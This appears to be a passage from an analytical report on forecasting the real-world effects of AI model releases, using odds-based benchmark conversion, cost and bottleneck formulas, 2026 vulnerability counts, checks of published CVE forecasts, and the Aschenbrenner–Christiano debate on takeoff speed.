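The results also arrive at different times. The company can report a doubling of output after one week and a 20 percent rise in merged work soon afterwards. It learns only two months later that the lasting gain is 18 percent. By then the queue, growing by 80 changes a week, will hold about 700 unread changes, many of which will no longer fit the current code.

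As at the hospital software supplier, more reviewers or a better automatic test would let the company merge more changes. Until it has either, it could tell its agents to propose only the 120 most valuable changes each week. The company would merge no more code than before, but the queue would stop growing, and it would save the cost of producing 80 changes a week that nobody has time to read.

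## Forecasting real effects from benchmark gains

Before a release, benchmark scores are often the only public numbers about a new model. On their own, they can be badly misleading. GPT-5 looked no better at hacking than its predecessor, then nearly doubled the number of sites XBOW's agent broke into. A forecaster can do better by also estimating how often the model will complete whole tasks in the user's harness, what each accepted result will cost, how many organisations are ready to use the model, and how much work the people downstream can take on.

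### From a score to a finished task

A gain in percentage points is hard to apply to other work. A gain of 8 points removes about a sixth of a model's failures if the model starts at 50 percent, but four fifths of them if it starts at 90 percent. Odds work better, as with the safety margin for untested harnesses. If a new model raises a benchmark score from 60 to 80 percent, the odds of success rise from 1.5 to 4, a factor of about 2.7. As a first guess, the forecaster can apply the same factor to each step of the user's own work. A step that succeeds 90 percent of the time has odds of 9, which would rise to 24, or a success rate of 96 percent.

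This calculation depends on the highest score a model can actually get on the benchmark. Some of ExploitGym's 898 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats 65 percent as a perfect score. The rise from 32.1 percent with GPT-5.6 Cyber to 48.5 percent with GPT-6 Cyber doubles the odds on the raw scores, but triples them if the 65 percent ceiling also applies to OpenAI's runs.

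Most useful jobs consist of many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing a job of n steps is

S = pⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Raising the success rate for each step from 90 to 98 percent makes a 5-step job about 1.5 times as likely to succeed and a 20-step job about 5.5 times as likely. A modest gain on a benchmark of short tasks can therefore mean a large gain in a pipeline that runs long jobs.

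A good harness can hide this jump or move it elsewhere. Suppose the harness notices a share r of failed steps and lets the model try each of those once more. The success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p) × r × p.

If the harness detects 80 percent of failures, the old model's success rate per step rises from 90 to 97.2 percent and the new model's from 98 to 99.6 percent. Switching models then raises success on 20-step jobs from 57 to 92 percent, a factor of 1.6, and on 100-step jobs from 6 to 65 percent, a factor of 11. An organisation with this harness would see a small effect if it kept to its existing short jobs and a large one if it had longer jobs waiting.

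Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly. *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, a guide from the security company Flare, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos succeeded 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a developer three hours, and half the time on tasks that take 16 hours. If a 16-hour task were simply a chain of three-hour tasks, success would be 0.8 to the power of 16/3, or about 30 percent. The model does better, perhaps because it recovers from some of its mistakes and because some long tasks contain only easy steps. The formula is most useful for judging whether a gain is likely to be large. A team can measure the gain's size by running the old and new models on a few dozen whole jobs.

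### What each accepted result costs

An organisation will use a model for a job only if the results are worth their cost. Let a be the price of one attempt, s the chance that it produces a real flaw, b the chance that it produces a false report, and h the cost of having a person read a report. The cost per accepted flaw is then

K = (a + (s + b) × h) / s.

In this invented example, a company will pay up to $250 per flaw.

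| | Old model | New model | Old model at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an attempt | $20 | $60 | $2 |
| Chance of a real flaw | 12% | 67% | 12% |
| Chance of a false report | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of reading a report | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| *Cost per accepted flaw* | *$350* | *$197* | *$200* |

The company has no reason to use the old model at its original price, but it would use the new one even at three times the price per attempt. It would also use the old model if it became ten times cheaper. Lower prices can therefore reach the same threshold and produce a real-world effect without any gain in the best benchmark score.

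In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 11 months, so the new model in the example mostly brings forward an effect that cheaper models would have had within a year. The rate for a particular task can be very different. On a science test that Epoch AI gives as an example, the cost of scoring 75 percent fell from about 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year.

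The estimate follows the cheapest model that reaches the score, so an organisation gets the full fall in cost only if it keeps switching models. Switching is easier with an interface that lets it replace the model. Cheaper models also save only so much, because people still have to read the reports. Even if the old model's attempts were free, this reading would cost the company $183 per accepted flaw.

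### Adding the people downstream

The bottleneck then sets the organisation's output. Let V be the number of real flaws the model reports each week, R the number of reports the reviewers can read, q the share of reports that are real, and F the number of flaws the engineers can fix. The number fixed each week is

Y = min(V, q × R, F).

Suppose three companies each make 100 attempts a week with the two models in the cost example. They find 12 real flaws a week with the old model and 67 with the new one.

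| Company | Reports it can read | Flaws it can fix | Fixed with old model | Fixed with new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 12 | 67 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 12 | 28 |
| C | 100 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The same release multiplies output by more than five at company A and leaves it unchanged at company C. Company B gains partly because fewer of the new model's reports are false. The old model sent the company's reviewers 22 reports a week, of which 12 were real. The reviewers now read 30 a week, the most they can handle, and 28 of those are real. If the share of real reports had stayed the same, only 16 of the 30 would be real.

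To forecast the total effect, one should calculate the change in Y for each organisation and add up the changes. Using average capacities gives too high an answer because company A's spare engineers can't fix company C's flaws. With the new model, the three companies fix a total of 107 flaws a week, but a forecast based on their average capacities would be 172.

The number of organisations is also uncertain. To estimate it, a developer can audit a random sample of the customers who run many automated jobs. Outsiders have to rely on announcements, such as Anthropic's about Project Glasswing.

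An organisation can add capacity if it spends enough. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found. But adding people quickly has risks. Outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies in the same week of November, and the paper cites reporting that rushed patches may have caused them. A forecast of finished work should subtract the fixes that people later have to undo.

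Some of the people downstream work outside the organizations in the pipeline. Many security teams rely on the US National Vulnerability Database for severity scores and lists of affected products. According to Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything*, the database can no longer keep up and now adds this information only for flaws that attackers are known to have used and for certain government and critical software. Security teams have to work out for themselves which of the other new flaws matter, which uses up some of the review capacity that a forecaster might have assumed was free.

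### Epoch AI's cyber index

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of how well benchmarks predict real effects, because public data exist on both. In its June study, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Indexes of this kind estimate one ability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

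Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have arrived in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people had thought the two models were equal. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks.

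Epoch AI also counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Mozilla and the Linux project. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May.

The two results do not show that a 7-month lead in capability more than tripled the number of serious flaws found, because they concern different skills. Most of the index measures how well a model exploits flaws, while the vulnerability counts depend on finding them. The best models had already saturated every public benchmark that Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain and may have come mostly from fewer false reports and better judgements of severity.

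Spending rose at the same time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI began a similar programme in May. Suppose the number of flaws found grows with the square root of spending, because the easy ones are found first. A sixfold rise in spending would then multiply findings by about 2.4 with no change of model, enough to explain all of April's increase. A thirteenfold rise would explain May's. Nobody has published what the 21 organisations spent, so higher spending is only a possible explanation for much of the increase. The modest result of the curl scan also suggests that earlier models could find many of the same flaws when somebody paid for a thorough search.

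The counts also use the date an organisation publishes a flaw, which can be months after it finds the flaw. Some flaws published in April came from work done before the announcement, and many that Mythos Preview found in April and May were still unpublished when Epoch AI wrote its study. A jump in the April count is therefore weak evidence about how many flaws were found that month.

Saturated benchmarks make capability gains hard to measure, because two models that both score near the maximum may still differ widely in ability. Armadin's co-founder told Axios that by late 2025 the company had decided public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". Newer tests such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench have helped, but models may saturate those too. A forecaster comparing several releases needs a test hard enough that none of them scores near the maximum.

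### Vulnerability counts to December

The counts kept rising after the June study. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the 21 organisations published about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before Mythos Preview was about 490, a figure Epoch AI revised up from 440 as old records changed.

For later months, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives figures for every organisation that publishes entries in the CVE catalogue.

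| Month | All CVEs | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| *2025 monthly average* | *3,983* | *1,634* |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| February | 4,417 | 1,905 |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 |

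The total for 2026 had reached 109,348 by 5 December, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, but that month's total was slightly lower than March's. The monthly total then grew by 14 to 26 percent each month from May to October. In April, serious CVEs were 57 percent above their 2025 average across all organisations, compared with 142 percent above the baseline at the 21 organisations in Epoch AI's study. This difference would be expected if well-prepared organisations with early access moved first, though they also received the credits first.

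Growth nearly stopped in November. The daily number of CVEs rose by 5 percent from October, and the daily number of serious ones fell by 3 percent. Researchers at Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos, had predicted in October that the surge would level off once AI had worked through old code, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). One flat month is not enough to confirm this, and growth would also flatten if the people who check and publish flaws had reached their limit while models kept finding more.

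It is also unclear how much of the rise came from AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who believes that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". The 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic are about 0.5 percent of its total for the year. The true share found with Anthropic's models is higher, because many of those findings are credited to someone else or to no one, but the low figure is still a reason not to attribute the surge to one release. Most of it seems to come from many researchers and companies using many tools.

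Attacks have increased less than published flaws on most measures. Talos reports that CVEs rose 105 percent, while additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose 37 percent. Microsoft's October release contained 1,415 advisories, up from about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited one of them. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an annualized rise of about two thirds. VulnCheck finds that the exploited share has stayed at around 1.4 percent, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. The three lists use different definitions, and all of them may grow as people discover past attacks. So far, a forecaster who assumed that harm would rise as fast as CVEs would probably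 have overestimated it.

### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

The yearly CVE count is one of the few figures with published forecasts that anyone can check. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the 90 percent interval as 30,012 to 117,673. At November's pace, the count will pass the top of that interval around 20 December and end the year near 124,000.

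FIRST's interval extends by the same factor, 1.98, above and below the median, which suggests that its forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If so, FIRST gave a total of 124,000 or more about a 4 percent chance. A good forecaster's 90 percent intervals should miss one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecasting method was bad. But FIRST's forecasting model used past records and publication trends, which contained no information about what a new AI model might do. FIRST did allow for a higher chance of exceeding the forecast than of falling short, and said that it would update its predictions every quarter.

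In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Jerry Gamblin (2026), who analyses CVE data, made a revised forecast with four more months of evidence. He found that the count through April was 46 percent above FIRST's forecast, but he took that forecast to be 43,757 for the year, well below the median FIRST had published. Against the published median, the count was only about 2 percent above an even monthly pace.

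Gamblin projected 65,632 CVEs for the year, and the actual count passed that number in September. His monthly forecasts became steadily worse.

| 2026 | Gamblin's forecast | Actual | Actual as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 1.3 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 1.7 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 2.6 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 3.1 |

Gamblin had good reason to expect slower growth. GitHub had been assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere, and published 3,528 more CVEs between January and April than in the same months of 2025. This increase made up more than half of the growth over the year and had little to do with new discoveries. Gamblin warned that his projection assumed existing publication patterns would continue. He also expected AI-assisted searching to become important in the second half of the year, but his statistical model could not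 include that expectation. He could have added a second scenario in which many organisations used the new models, and given it a probability.

A forecast based on judgement came closer. *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*, from the security company KnowBe4, predicted more than 100,000 CVEs when the year was on pace for 57,000. Its first reason was that people would use AI to write far more code, and more code contains more bugs. Much of the actual increase came from flaws in old code, so the forecast was right about the number but at least partly wrong about the cause. It also gave no range, so it is hard to tell whether its accuracy was due to skill or luck.

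Forecasts of AI capability have been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete doubled every 8 months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether this is the start of a faster trend. Over six months, the two estimates imply that task length grows by factors of 1.7 and 2.4, so the choice between them matters even before anyone tries to predict real effects.

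FIRST's forecast for next year also looks too low. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* reports medians of 51,018 CVEs for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028. At November's pace, the count would reach the 2027 figure in three months. Forecasts of software output are much harder to score, because no public catalogue counts finished software the way the CVE programme counts flaws.

### Whether the value of AI arrives in a jump

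*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a theoretical argument that improvements in AI could have sudden effects. Aschenbrenner argues that today's models need a lot of tedious integration work before a company can profit from them. He expects developers to build a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can join a company much as a new employee would. If it arrives before companies have finished integrating the weaker models, much of those models' value will never have been realised, and the economic value of AI will jump.

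In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives reasons to expect AI's effects to arrive more gradually. Before anyone builds a system that is extremely good at a valuable job, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and people will have strong incentives to use it. The stronger system then enters a world that its predecessors have already changed. Christiano considers the objection that slow deployment might keep the weaker systems out of use. He answers that some systems will take an intermediate amount of time to deploy, between the slow and the fast. He was writing about the growth of the world economy, and expected its output to double over four years before it ever doubled in one.

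Suppose three successive models could produce 10, 30 and 100 fixes a week at a company that had fully integrated them. Aschenbrenner's company does not integrate the first two, so its output goes from 0 to 100 when the third model arrives and needs no integration. A company with a working pipeline goes from 10 to 30 to 100. Its last jump is 70 instead of 100 because it was already getting some value from the weaker models, which supports Christiano. But that jump still arrives within weeks, and having used the earlier models does not spread it out. How smooth the path is for this company depends on how far apart successive models are.

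Ready-made pipelines therefore weaken Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting a jump in value, which is that nobody had done the integration work. But value can also jump when that work is already done and the next model passes a threshold, such as the one for long jobs.

The vulnerability data fit both views at different scales. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose about sixfold in April, but the CVE total for all organisations took six months to triple. If organisations pass their thresholds at different times, many sudden changes add up to a fairly smooth curve. Weaker AI systems were also widely used beforehand, as Christiano would expect. The curl project alone had fixed hundreds of bugs with the help of earlier AI tools.

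This smoothing could weaken if more organisations used the same toolkits and got each new model on the same day, because they would then pass their thresholds together. So far, staged releases have given some organisations new models later than others.

Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that no current model is a drop-in worker. Bank of America needed 1,000 contractors because the model found flaws without doing the rest of the job. A system that could also review, fix and release the software would raise every term in the formula for Y at once and have a much larger effect than anything in the 2026 data. Comparing newcomers with prepared organisations after each release could test the two views. If newcomers start to benefit just as quickly, integration work no longer matters much, and organisations that ignored earlier models could produce the jump Aschenbrenner describes. If prepared organisations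 stay well ahead, Christiano's gradual path is more likely.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model and wants to know how many more flaws per week organisations with ready pipelines will be fixing eight weeks after the release. The numbers in this example are invented.

On a benchmark that is still hard for both models, the old model scores 60 percent and the new one 80 percent. At a typical ready organisation, a search takes about 20 steps and the old model completes 12 percent of searches, which implies 90 percent success per step. If the odds of success per step rise by the same factor as on the benchmark, the new model will succeed at 96 percent of steps and complete 44 percent of searches (0.96²⁰). Benchmark gains don't carry over reliably, so the developer also considers success rates of 94 and 98 percent per step, which give 29 and 67 percent of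 searches completed.

The organisation spends $2,000 a week on the model. An attempt costs $20 with the old model and $25 with the new one, so the number of attempts falls from 100 to 80. The number of real flaws found rises from 12 a week to about 35, and the model cost of each one falls from about $165 to $57. Reviewers can confirm 40 flaws a week. Engineers can fix about 25, though the developer's survey suggests that the figure could be as low as 18 or as high as 35. The output is therefore

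min(35, 40, 25) = 25,

which is 13 more than before. The developer believes that 200 organisations are ready, so the central forecast is 2,600 extra fixes a week.

The developer then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Extra fixes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step | 94% | 96% | 98% | 2,200 to 2,600 |
| Flaws each organisation can fix | 18 | 25 | 35 | 1,200 to 4,600 |
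| Ready organisations | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,300 to 3,900 |

The forecast depends most on how many flaws each organisation can fix. The model's success rate barely affects it, because even the middle value gives engineers more flaws than they can fix. The developer would therefore learn more by asking another 20 customers how many flaws their engineers can fix than by running another benchmark.

The forecast is 600 extra fixes a week if all three assumptions take their low values and 6,900 if they all take their high values. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the assumptions are independent, and each has a 25 percent chance of taking its low value, a 50 percent chance of its middle value and a 25 percent chance of its high value, the result has an 89 percent chance of falling between 1,100 and 4,600. The median is 2,300, slightly below the central forecast.

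A result outside that range after eight weeks would count strongly against the forecast, but the total could also be right by accident, for example if twice as many organisations were ready and each gained half as much. The queues are a better test. If engineers are the bottleneck, a typical organisation should fix about 25 flaws a week while its backlog of confirmed flaws grows by about 10. If it fixes only 15 and the backlog isn't growing, the engineers are waiting for work, and the developer was wrong to expect the benchmark gain to carry over to the pipeline.
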